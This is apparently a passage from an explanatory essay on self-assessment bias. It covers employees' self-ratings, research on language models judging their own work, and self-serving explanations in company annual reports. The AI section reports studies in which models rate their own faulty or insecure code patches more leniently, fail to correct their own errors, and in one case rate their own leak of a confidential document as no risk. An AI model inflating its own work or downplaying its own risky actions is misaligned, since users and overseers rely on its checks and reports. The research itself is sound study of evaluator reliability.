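These three results may not be independent, because a later meta-analysis can include studies that an earlier one covered. A correlation of 0.22 is also weak. If you picked two employees at random, the one with the higher self-rating would have the higher supervisor rating about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, assuming both sets of ratings follow a bell curve.

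Heidemeier and Moser also found that self-ratings averaged 0.32 standard deviations higher than supervisors' ratings in 89 Western samples with 35,417 people. With a gap of this size, if supervisors put 23 per cent of their staff in the top categories, about 34 per cent of the staff would put themselves there. Shapiro and Dessler's 65 per cent is therefore far from typical.

### Raised averages and wrong rankings

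As with an agent's forecasts, a raised average and a low correlation are different faults, and a group can have either one without the other. Suppose a supervisor rates five employees out of 10, and they rate themselves in one of two ways:

| | Supervisor's rating | Self-rating if everyone adds a point | Self-rating if the order is jumbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 6 |
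| Chloe | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Dev | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Eva | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| **Average** | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| **Correlation with supervisor** | | 1 | 0 |

Employees' self-ratings can be too high on average, or they can rank employees wrongly. If everyone adds a point to an accurate rating, the ratings are inflated, but a manager could still use them to choose whom to promote. If accurate ratings are shuffled among employees, the average stays right, but the manager can't use them to tell who is better. When a language model grades its own output, we can likewise check whether its grades are too high on average and whether better outputs get higher grades.

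Employees' self-ratings are modestly inflated, by 0.32 standard deviations. Their weak correlation with supervisors' ratings, 0.22, is a worse fault, because it makes self-ratings a poor guide to which employees the supervisor thinks are good.

### Is the supervisor right?

When an employee and a supervisor disagree about the employee's performance, either could be wrong. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* reports that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee's overall performance correlate at only 0.52 on average. If the part they agree on is the employee's real performance, one supervisor's ratings correlate with real performance at the square root of 0.52, or 0.72. Even if employees rated themselves with perfect accuracy, their ratings would therefore correlate with one supervisor's at only 0.72.

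Dividing the 0.22 correlation between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings by 0.72, to correct for supervisors' inconsistency, gives about 0.31. Heidemeier and Moser's corrected figure is 0.34. The inconsistency therefore lowers the measured agreement somewhat, but self-ratings would be a weak guide to performance even without it.

Supervisors also tend to let one impression of an employee affect all their ratings of that person. Several of the studies that Fisher and Russ review found slightly more of this "halo error" in supervisors' ratings than in self-ratings. For example, a boss who likes an employee's reports may also rate her planning and teamwork highly, while the employee herself can tell that her planning is poor.

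In a 1978 study by Holzbach, people rated themselves higher than both their superiors and their peers did on four of seven aspects of performance. The peers' lower ratings make it less likely that harsh superiors explain the whole gap, but peers may have their own reasons to give one another low ratings.

Objective tests avoid both problems. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings correlated at 0.30 with objective tests, on average, and at 0.22 with other people's judgments. But each average covers only four meta-analyses, and one of those on objective tests, about language skills, had an unusually high correlation of 0.63. Without it, the average for objective tests would be about 0.19, so the difference is weak evidence that errors by the judges lower the correlation.

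Language learners constantly find out whether others understand them, which may be why they know their own level. People seldom learn whether they read someone's face correctly, and for that kind of skill the correlation was only 0.09. Feedback may therefore matter more than who does the scoring. (These tests measured ability, and an able employee can still do a job badly.)

### Better than average

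Researchers can look for inflated self-ratings without relying on supervisors by asking people how they compare with their peers. In a 1977 survey at the University of Nebraska, 94 per cent of the faculty rated themselves as above-average teachers. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined such comparisons from 291 samples and over 950,000 people. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above an average peer. Five large samples supplied about 95 per cent of the participants, but an analysis without them also gave 0.78.

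Heidemeier and Moser's figure of 0.32 compares a self-rating with a supervisor's rating, while 0.78 compares it with the person's own idea of an average peer. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that people exaggerate more to researchers than to their bosses.

The effect was 0.89 for personality traits but only 0.51 for abilities, which are probably closer to job performance. The estimate for abilities is also less certain. If journals had strongly favoured studies that found the effect, the corrected estimate would be 0.09. Zell and colleagues found little sign of such bias overall, but they consider it a greater concern for abilities.

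Critics have identified several reasons why people could appear to overrate themselves without wanting to. One is that a few extreme cases can shift the average so far that most people really are better than average, as happens with the risk of divorce. Some studies avoid this problem by asking people what percentage of their peers they outrank, and the effect in those studies was 0.62.

People also know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. Suppose everyone in an office expects scores of around 50 on a training test, but the test is easy and they all score 90. Each person can tell that it went well and guesses 85 for themselves. They know less about how the others did, so they guess that the average was 70. Everyone then believes they beat the average, even though vanity didn't affect their guesses. If the test is unexpectedly hard and they all score 10, they might guess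 15 for themselves and 30 for the others for the same reason, so everyone believes they did worse than average.

In seven samples that covered both easy and hard abilities, Zell and colleagues found that people rated themselves 1.10 standard deviations above average on the easy ones and 0.52 below average on the hard ones. Employees spend most of their time on work they have learned to do, so many could sincerely believe they are better at it than their colleagues.

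### What noise can explain

Regression to the mean can also make noise in the ratings look like bias. When two measures are only loosely related, people with an extreme score on one tend to be closer to average on the other. In the jumbled ratings, Ana and Ben, whom the supervisor rated lowest, overrate themselves, while Chloe and Dev underrate themselves. Someone who looked only at Ana and Ben would conclude that poor performers are deluded, although the group's average self-rating is not inflated.

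The effect is large at the correlations found in workplaces. Suppose self-ratings and supervisors' ratings both average 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.22. Employees rated 45 by their supervisor will rate themselves about 57 on average, 12 points higher, and those rated 75 will rate themselves about 63, 12 points lower. This may explain much of Thornton's 1968 finding that the people a panel of superiors judged least promotable disagreed most with their bosses and consistently overrated themselves.

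But noise can't explain all of the inflation. Noise makes some people rate themselves too high and others too low, so it doesn't raise a group's average, and Heidemeier and Moser found a raised average. Noise also moves poor performers' estimates towards the middle but not past it, whereas Zell and colleagues cite research in which people who scored in the bottom half of a test tended to place themselves above average.

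### Do employees believe their ratings?

Employees who overrate themselves may believe what they write, or they may be trying to influence the reader. In a 1959 study by Parker and others, employees rated their own performance as they saw it, then as they thought their superiors saw it. The second rating was lower than the first but still higher than the ratings their superiors gave. The employees therefore knew that their superiors thought less of their work than they themselves did, but underestimated the difference.

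More feedback might not have resolved these disagreements. Ilgen and colleagues found in 1981 that employees and their supervisors still disagreed right after an appraisal interview with a great deal of feedback. In an experiment by Stone and Stone, one source told people that their work was very good and a second told them it was merely acceptable. People found the first source more credible and relied on it when they assessed themselves. This fits Gilovich's account, in which people hold evidence to a lower standard when it supports a conclusion they welcome.

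The clearest evidence that people believe their inflated self-ratings comes from experiments with money at stake. According to Zell and colleagues, people who think they are above average will bet that they can outrank others on an objective test, and paying people for accurate self-assessments doesn't eliminate the overrating. Someone who exaggerated only to impress others should stop when it costs them money. However, these experiments didn't study job appraisals, where an inflated rating might earn the employee a raise.

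Research on whether people expect their self-ratings to be checked also gives some support to the idea that they inflate them to make a good impression. Mabe and West's 1982 review of 55 studies found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings of ability and measured performance, with wide variation. Fisher and Russ list conditions under which agreement was higher, including when people had experience of rating themselves, when they expected a comparison with objective measures, and when they judged themselves against others instead of an absolute standard.

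A higher correlation doesn't show that people stopped exaggerating. If everyone adds a point for show and drops it when they expect a check, the average falls but the correlation stays the same. Expecting a check might raise the correlation by restraining the people who exaggerate most, or by making everyone think harder about their work. *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* studied employees under the conditions that Mabe and West's review had identified as favourable and found no inflation, on average, compared with supervisors' ratings. Several conditions applied together, so the result can't be attributed to checking alone.

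Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, studied people who graded their own essays and expected to explain, justify and defend the grade. That expectation might lead people to drop a claim they never believed, or to look for weaknesses in the essay and change their minds. A researcher could tell which had happened by asking for a second, anonymous grade afterwards.

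Employees have a stronger reason to exaggerate their performance when ratings affect pay than when they only guide training. But a lower rating for training isn't necessarily more honest, because an employee who wants to go on a course may gain by admitting to weaknesses. Supervisors may also be more generous when pay is at stake, which would shrink the gap between their ratings and employees' own even if employees exaggerated more. A study of pay therefore has to examine both supervisors' ratings and self-ratings. Kerst's *The Influence of Individual and Contextual Variables on the Rating Behaviors* used a suitable design, in which psychology students rated performance as the worker, a peer, a subordinate or a supervisor, for either administrative or developmental purposes.

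### Clear and vague criteria

Employees and the people who rate them agree more about work that can be counted. *Factors Affecting the Convergence of Self-Peer Ratings on Contextual and Task Performance* (2000), a study of 408 workers, found that self-ratings were closest to coworkers' ratings on the quantity of work. Parker and others found that subordinates and superiors disagreed most about leadership potential. Zell and Krizan report an average correlation of 0.28 for self-ratings of specific skills and 0.18 for general ones.

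A vague question lets people define the quality being rated to suit themselves. An employee who speaks up in meetings may think leadership means speaking up, while a quiet colleague may think it means listening, and both can sincerely rate themselves highly. However, vague claims are also safer to exaggerate because they are hard to disprove. Employees may therefore overrate themselves more on vague criteria than on clear ones either because they believe their ratings or because they want to look good.

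The study of 408 workers also asked about contextual performance, meaning contributions beyond assigned tasks, such as helping colleagues. Workers who rated their own contextual performance lower than their coworkers rated it tended to score higher on measures of self-monitoring (adjusting one's behaviour to an audience) and social desirability (wanting to make a good impression). This is the study's one sign of self-presentation, and it suggests that some people who care about their image hold their ratings down.

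### Modesty in East Asian samples

Heidemeier and Moser's estimate of inflation covers only Western samples, and psychologists disagree about how far such findings extend to East Asia, where modesty norms discourage boasting. Some evidence suggests that people there rate themselves less favourably. Others, including Zell's co-author Constantine Sedikides, argue that people everywhere want to see themselves positively, and that they overrate themselves most on qualities their culture values.

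Across all 291 samples, the better-than-average effect did not differ reliably between cultures. But those studies also differed in what they asked, so Zell and colleagues looked separately at studies that had tested both groups in the same way:

| | European American samples | East Asian samples |
|---|---|---|
| All qualities (11 studies) | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Individualistic traits, such as being independent (3 studies) | 1.20 | 0.41 |
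| Collectivistic traits, such as being loyal (3 studies) | 0.96 | 1.03 |

East Asian ratings were lower only on individualistic traits, whereas a general norm against boasting should have lowered them on both kinds of trait. This favours Sedikides's position, but only three studies made the comparison, one of them his own, and the meta-analysis left out research published in other languages.

These studies also mostly measured personality traits, so they don't establish how modest East Asian employees are about their work. If the pattern carries over, it will depend on which qualities the appraisal form asks about. Employees in Seoul might rate themselves much lower than employees in Chicago on initiative, but just as high on teamwork. An employer with offices in both cities could compare signed and anonymous ratings to see whether the lower ratings for initiative only reflect politeness.

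## Language models grading their own work

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grades help to rank models and guide post-training. A model used as a grader sometimes has to grade its own answers, and it may be too generous, as many employees are when they rate themselves.

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 tended to favour their own summaries of news articles when comparing them with others. This preference was correlated with the models' ability to recognise which summaries were theirs.

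This kind of test is hard to interpret because the model's own answer may be the better one. Suppose a strong model and a weak one both answer 100 questions, and the strong model's answer is better on 80 of them. A perfect judge would choose the strong model's answer 80 times. If the strong model is the judge and chooses its own answer 85 times, most of those choices are correct.

To separate quality from bias, researchers compare the judge's votes with independent "gold" judgments. In mathematics and programming, a program can check which answer is right. For open-ended questions, some researchers use a majority vote of three models that wrote none of the answers. They can then look only at the questions where the judge's own answer was worse. In the example, the strong model might choose its own answer on 78 of the 80 questions where that answer was better and on 7 of the 20 where it was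 worse. Only the second figure, 35 per cent, could show bias, because all seven of those votes are mistakes.

### Judges that would have been wrong anyway

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this measure exaggerates self-preference. A model often gives a worse answer because the question is too hard for it, and that may also make the answers too hard for it to judge. If it can only guess, it will choose its own worse answer about half the time, even without any bias.

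Their solution is to replace the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. Suppose the judge gives its own bad answers an average 35 per cent chance of being the better of the two, and gives other models' bad answers 31 per cent. Only the 4-point difference is self-preference, and the other 31 points come from the judge's general difficulty with those questions.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies. They found that the judge's uncertainty accounted, on average, for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and that half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

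That average covers about 50 combinations of judge and test, and the results varied widely. In 17 of them, the judge favoured its own bad answers no more than other models' bad answers. But some of the larger models kept a substantial bias. These are the results for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Self-preference left after the control |
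|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The control therefore changes both how biased the models look and which ones look most biased. On a set of programming problems, it moved the largest Qwen model from near the bottom to the top of a ranking of eleven judges by apparent bias.

The 2024 summary test showed the opposite. Among summaries that GPT-5 had rated as worse, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own than another model's. This result depends on GPT-5's ratings, but it leaves little support for self-preference in the experiment that made the idea well known.

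The bias that remains on other tests may not be favouritism either. A model that wrongly answers B to a multiple-choice question may make the same mistake when it judges, and would then favour B whichever model wrote it. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake. The results were similar but less precise, so repeated mistakes probably don't explain all of the remaining bias.

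### Models that mark themselves down

Some models judge their own answers more harshly than others'. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer the same 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Each of the 20 then compared its own answers with others whose scores were within a quarter of a point of its own. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and its vote counted only if it chose the same answer both times.

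For a baseline, the researchers had each model compare pairs of similarly scored answers from other models, and counted how often it chose whichever answer they had marked in advance as the target. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three were close to zero. These six cover the range:

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target answer in the baseline | Difference in points |
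|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B almost never chose the same answer when the order changed, so it was mostly responding to position.

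Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but it probably can't do so completely. In the baseline, a judge that prefers long answers will choose the target about as often as the other answer, because either one may be longer. But this preference will favour the judge's own work if it also writes long answers, and will make it seem biased against itself if it writes short ones. The split between eight and nine may therefore partly reflect how well each model's writing matches its preferences as a judge.

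The quality scores were also imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by more than a quarter of a point on about half of the answers, so many of the "equal" pairs may have differed in quality. Three human experts sorted some of the hardest cases by quality, and they agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether two answers were equally good 79.8 per cent of the time.

Human judgments are a better standard for open-ended answers. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected them for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve model judges. They tested whether judges favoured models from their own family, such as Llama or GPT, and found this bias in nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model. The bias was clearest in judgments of overall quality and of how natural the answer sounded. Ten of the judges also chose the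 longer answer more often than people did.

### Criteria that a program can check

A judge's taste can affect its answer to a vague question about quality, so precise criteria might remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* using rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no requirements. Twelve models judged their own work and one another's on three benchmarks. The first contains instructions such as "no commas", and the second consists of hidden tests for computer programs. A program can check every requirement in both. The third covers medical conversations and includes subjective requirements, such as those about tone.

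The researchers counted how often the judge wrongly marked a failed requirement as met. They then divided its error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means that the judge wrongly passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models.

| Judge | Simple instructions | Hidden program tests | Medical conversations |
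|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Some bias remains even when there is a definite right answer, though the amount depends heavily on the task. On simple instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant bias in only two. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which marked its own work down in the study of 20 models, wrongly passed its own failures more often than others' on the program tests.

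GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because it judged other models so accurately. It got 97 per cent of all its verdicts on the program tests right. A model that wrongly passed 1 per cent of other models' failures and 20 per cent of its own would have a ratio of 20, even though it caught 80 per cent of its own failures.

A strong programmer's mistakes may also be harder to spot than a weak one's, so the researchers grouped programs by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest, where it passed none of its own failing programs. Difficulty therefore explains some of the original ratio, but a large gap remains on harder programs.

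Shared misunderstandings could explain more of it. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem and writes code to match, it may misread the problem the same way when it judges the code. Other judges might not make that mistake, so grouping programs by general difficulty wouldn't remove its effect. This explanation would fit GPT-5's leniency towards the related model GPT-oss-120B, for which the ratio was nearly 12, since related models may make similar mistakes. It would also fit the smaller ratios for instructions like "no commas", which are hard to misunderstand.

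The medical conversations had no answer key, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models from different families as the standard. Against that standard, and after adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself between 4 and 5 points too high out of 100, and the small Gemma-4B scored itself almost 11 points too high. A few points can change the order of models at the top of a ranking.

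### Familiarity, length and recognition

A model might favour its own text because the text is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when the model can easily predict each next word. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model, and Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models acting as judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it. If so, the bias should disappear among equally predictable answers.

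Pombal and colleagues made that comparison with the nine open models among their judges. In the most predictable quarter of the programs, the judges still passed their own failures 1.48 times as often as other models' failures. On the medical conversations the ratio was 1.03, but most of these judges had already shown little bias there. Familiarity may contribute to self-preference, but it doesn't explain the results for programs.

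Self-preference was also stronger when the judge's own answers were longer, both for programs and in medical conversations. The researchers suggest that long answers are harder to evaluate. If so, length would increase bias by making mistakes harder to notice, which is different from a general preference for long answers.

The clearest association was with whether judges recognised their own work. When the nine judges had to guess which programs were their own, the ratio was 1.88 for those they correctly claimed and 0.72 for those they failed to recognise. This suggests that recognising its own work makes a judge lenient, but it may also be that thinking a program is correct leads a model to guess that it wrote it. To find out, a researcher would have to change how recognisable the program is without changing what it does, for example by renaming its variables.

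### The same patch in two places

All of these studies compare a model's answers with other answers, which may differ in ways the researchers did not control. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by keeping the work the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation.

The software around a model marks each turn of a conversation as the user's or the model's. In the baseline, the researchers put a code patch in the user's turn of a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the second condition, the same patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. The study covered ten models, and its tasks also included rating the safety of code and of actions such as forwarding an email.

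The patches were solutions to problems from SWE-bench, whose automated tests showed which ones worked. These results appear to be for GPT-5's patches only:

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC when GPT-5 rated its own patches |
|---|---|
| In the user's turn | 0.99 |
| In the model's earlier turn | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

A working patch gets a lower rating than a faulty one in about 1 in 100 pairs at 0.99, and in about 11 in 100 at 0.89.

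GPT-5 became worse at telling working patches from faulty ones because its ratings rose mostly for the faulty ones. Working patches may have gained less because many already had high ratings and little room to rise, so the difference isn't necessarily a sign of vanity. Either way, the change is bad for users, who need to catch the faulty patches.

The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that judges in the earlier study by Kaddour and colleagues did little better than chance when they read finished patches from harder tasks. The faulty patches behind the 0.99 figure were probably easier to spot, so the drop may differ in size on harder work. Kaddour and colleagues also showed that an agent can be overconfident without any self-preference.

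The position of the work had larger effects on some safety ratings. In one test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in program files that led models to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with such code when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself earlier in the conversation. Reversals in the other direction, with the higher risk rating given to the model's own action, were a fifth to a tenth as common.

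Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the safety of code did not consistently improve its ratings. A simpler remedy is to move the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating, as in the experiments' baseline condition. But the experiments used short conversations, so they don't show how large the bias is after an agent has worked on a job for hours.

### Does a model need vanity to do this?

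Khullar and colleagues tested whether models rate insecure patches higher when told that they wrote them. With the patch in the user's turn, the researchers told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. For any given model, average ratings in these three conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale. The large changes in ratings appeared when the patch was in the model's own turn.

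Placing work in the model's turn was usually not enough by itself to cause the bias, though. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own earlier replies, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. In the programming tests, the bias was strongest when the model had written the patch and the patch appeared in its turn.

The model may avoid a low rating because it would be inconsistent with its earlier reply. In human writing, people who have just offered a solution seldom call it worthless, and a model may have learned to do the same. But this should affect any patch in the model's turn, including one written by GPT-5, so the model may also need some sign that the text is its own, such as a familiar style. Khullar and colleagues describe the earlier reply as a kind of commitment but leave the mechanism to future research.

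This looks a little like the behavior of Staw's students, who gave more money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. However, a model in a new conversation has no memory of making the choice. Its ratings still rose when the researchers inserted its saved patch into the conversation as an earlier reply, so whatever acts as the commitment must be in the text or in how the model processes it.

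Other tests in the same study gave weaker or opposite results. The researchers presented essays from outside sources as the model's own replies and asked how harmful they were. Three of the ten models rated the essays less harmful than in the baseline, but seven rated them more harmful. A general tendency for models to make themselves look good doesn't easily explain those seven results, unless harsher ratings make the models look responsible.

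Names for the bias can suggest more than the evidence supports. Yang and colleagues call a judge "Machiavellian" if it can tell good answers from bad but still favours its own. Their experiment shows that a model can do both, but it doesn't show that the model uses its judgment strategically.

The dependence on both position and authorship also means that a test can overstate how well an agent will check its own code. If a developer tests the checker on saved code from another model, it could have an AUROC of 0.99. That might fall to 0.89 once the agent starts checking its own code, and the developer could not have predicted the drop from the original test.

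### Errors that models leave uncorrected

A model can also fail to correct its own mistake when nobody asks it for a rating. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, which gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, the model pointed out the error when it was in the user's message but ended its reply without correcting it when the error was its own.

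Tsui's study used trivial questions, school mathematics problems, and harder problems with real errors from other models' solutions. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as the proportional fall in accuracy when an error is in the model's own reply instead of the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error and 28 per cent after the same error in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent.

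The average blind spot for 14 open models was 64.5 per cent. None were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Two Anthropic models had smaller blind spots, 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

The planted errors weren't the models' own, and many were easy for them to recognise, so the 64.5 per cent figure isn't the share of their own errors that models overlook. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Changing the apparent speaker therefore wouldn't have helped with most natural mistakes, perhaps because the model didn't know the right answer.

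The two conditions also seem to call for different responses. A user who writes a question followed by a wrong answer may appear to want the answer checked. But when the answer is in the model's own turn, the model has usually done what the user wanted, so stopping is a natural next step. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, the user asked for a rating every time. This difference may explain why another model's errors escaped notice when placed in the model's own turn in Tsui's study, while another model's patches in that position did not get inflated ratings in the study by Khullar and colleagues. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role.

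Tsui thinks the main cause is the example answers that developers use in post-training. These rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction, because people usually tidy up an answer before they share it. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "However" and "Hmm". The typical answer in the usual collections contained none, while the typical example in two collections of text from reasoning models contained 30 and 170. The examples from reasoning models are probably much longer, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference.

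An experiment gives better support for this explanation. When Tsui trained a model further on 5,306 examples of an error followed by a correction, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error had a similar effect without training. Both results suggest that the models could often correct planted errors but didn't.

Tsui also studied the internal states of two small models, one Llama and one Qwen. Tsui calculated the average difference between their states after a user's error and after their own, and used it to represent the change of role. When Tsui shifted the models' internal states along this difference, they began to correct errors in their own replies. The role of the speaker therefore affects whether these models correct an error. But the word "Wait" seemed to work through a largely separate process, so role can't be the whole explanation.

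### Models that put their own name with good words

The boldest claim that language models favour themselves comes from a test in which they didn't grade any work. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and unpleasant ones, such as "hate" and "war". The model had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. An answer counted as self-favouring if the model put its own name with a pleasant word or its rival's with an unpleasant one. A model with no preference would give self-favouring answers about 50 per cent of the time.

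On the companies' public websites, the figures were between 87 and 98 per cent for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. But when the researchers used GPT-4o through the programmers' interface, its preference disappeared. The website appears to give the model a hidden instruction that it is ChatGPT, and the programmers' interface doesn't. Lehr and colleagues could therefore tell the model it was either ChatGPT or a rival.

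| What GPT-4o learned about its identity | Answers that favoured GPT over Gemini | Answers that favoured GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 51% |
| It was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| It was the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference also shifted towards whichever name it was given, though less completely. When the researchers told it that it was GPT, its preference for Gemini over GPT fell from 99 to 56 per cent.

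These results show that a stated identity can strongly affect how a model sorts words. They don't show that the model has a lasting attachment to itself, because GPT-4o favoured whichever company's model it had just been told it was. The model may simply have learned from human writing that people connect themselves with good things.

Another possibility is that the models were role-playing. The researchers tested this by adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's preference didn't change. But a model could follow both instructions imperfectly, or fail to see the word task as a test of neutrality. The unchanged preference is stronger evidence against deliberate role-playing than against a learned association between a name and good words.

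"Extreme" also describes the consistency of the answers better than the strength of the preference. The model has to choose between two names for every word. A slight preference could lead it to put its own name after the first pleasant word, and it might then do the same for the other pleasant words to keep a pattern. The reply would look almost completely biased, although it reflected in effect a single choice. If this happened in nearly all 240 replies, the statistical effect would be enormous however weak the original preference was.

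Telling a model which model it was changed nearly every answer in the word task, but telling it who wrote a patch hardly changed its rating. The model has more to judge by in the patch task because it can examine the code, while nothing about the word "peace" connects it to GPT or Gemini. Lehr and colleagues report that self-preference also appeared when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies connected with their makers. A researcher could test how much this matters in practice by varying the candidates' quality and measuring how much better a candidate connected with a rival company has to be before the model chooses that person.

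## Blaming circumstances for failure, in company letters and agents' accounts

Chief executives explain their companies' results, including bad ones, in the letter to shareholders that comes with each annual report. In the early 1980s, researchers began using these letters as evidence of self-serving bias.

Researchers code a letter by finding each statement that gives a cause for a result, then marking whether the result was good or bad and whether the cause was inside or outside the company. "Our new factory raised profits" is a good result with an internal cause, and "oil prices cut our margins" is a bad result with an external one. The pattern is self-serving if internal causes are more common for good results than for bad ones.

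In 1983, James Bettman and Barton Weitz compared the causes companies gave for good and bad results in 181 annual reports from 1972 and 1974. Companies attributed bad results to external, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often than good ones. Tsang (2002), in *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, found the same general pattern in 208 reports from Singapore. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, found it in letters from public utilities.

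The coding shows an asymmetry, but it doesn't show that anyone's explanation was wrong. Oil prices rose steeply between 1972 and 1974, so a company that blamed them in 1974 may have been right. To find a bias, a researcher would need an independent account of each company's results, perhaps from analysts with no stake in the company.

### Companies that accept the blame

Salancik and Meindl found a more complicated pattern in a 1984 study, which compared 18 years of chief executives' explanations at companies with stable and unstable performance. Managers of the unstable companies claimed more responsibility for both good and bad results. They seemed reluctant to blame events they couldn't control, and when they did blame the environment, they also announced executive changes.

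Salancik and Meindl think these managers were trying to look in control. A manager who blames the weather for a bad year avoids the fault, but also admits to not controlling the company's results. In *An Examination of the Effect of the President's Letter*, Kaplan, Pourciau and Reckers cite this study, Bettman and Weitz's study, and Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer's *The justification of organizational performance* (1983) as evidence that the letters are generally "self-serving". That is fair only if the term covers any explanation that helps the writer. The narrower sense requires both crediting oneself and blaming others, and the managers of the unstable companies did only the first.

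Investors may also respond well when companies accept blame. Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens reported in 2004 that companies whose annual reports gave internal, controllable reasons for bad results had higher share prices a year later. Salancik and Meindl also found better later performance at companies that used the strategies they describe. Neither result shows that the wording helped. Managers may be more willing to accept blame for a problem they already know how to fix, in which case their companies would have recovered whatever they wrote.

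### The size of the bias

Most research on self-serving explanations studies individuals, and it provides strong evidence that people explain good events in more self-crediting ways than bad ones. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, combined 266 studies and found an average difference of 0.96 standard deviations between the two kinds of explanation. If both follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen explanation of a good event would be more self-crediting than a randomly chosen explanation of a bad one about 75 per cent of the time.

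Besides credit and blame, their measure includes how lasting and how general people think a cause is, so someone who says "I failed because I was tired that day" shows some of the bias without blaming anyone else.

| Samples | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.05 |
| Other Western countries | 0.70 |
| Asia | 0.30 |
| People with depression | 0.21 |

Allen, Robson and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases*, combined 69 studies of how 10,515 athletes explained real sporting results. The difference between how athletes explained wins and losses was 0.62 for their own results, and 0.63 when they explained their team's results by causes inside or outside the team. It was only 0.28 when they divided responsibility between themselves and their teammates, but that figure comes from just four effects.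 There was some publication bias, so the true values may be lower.

### Can people do this without wanting to look good?

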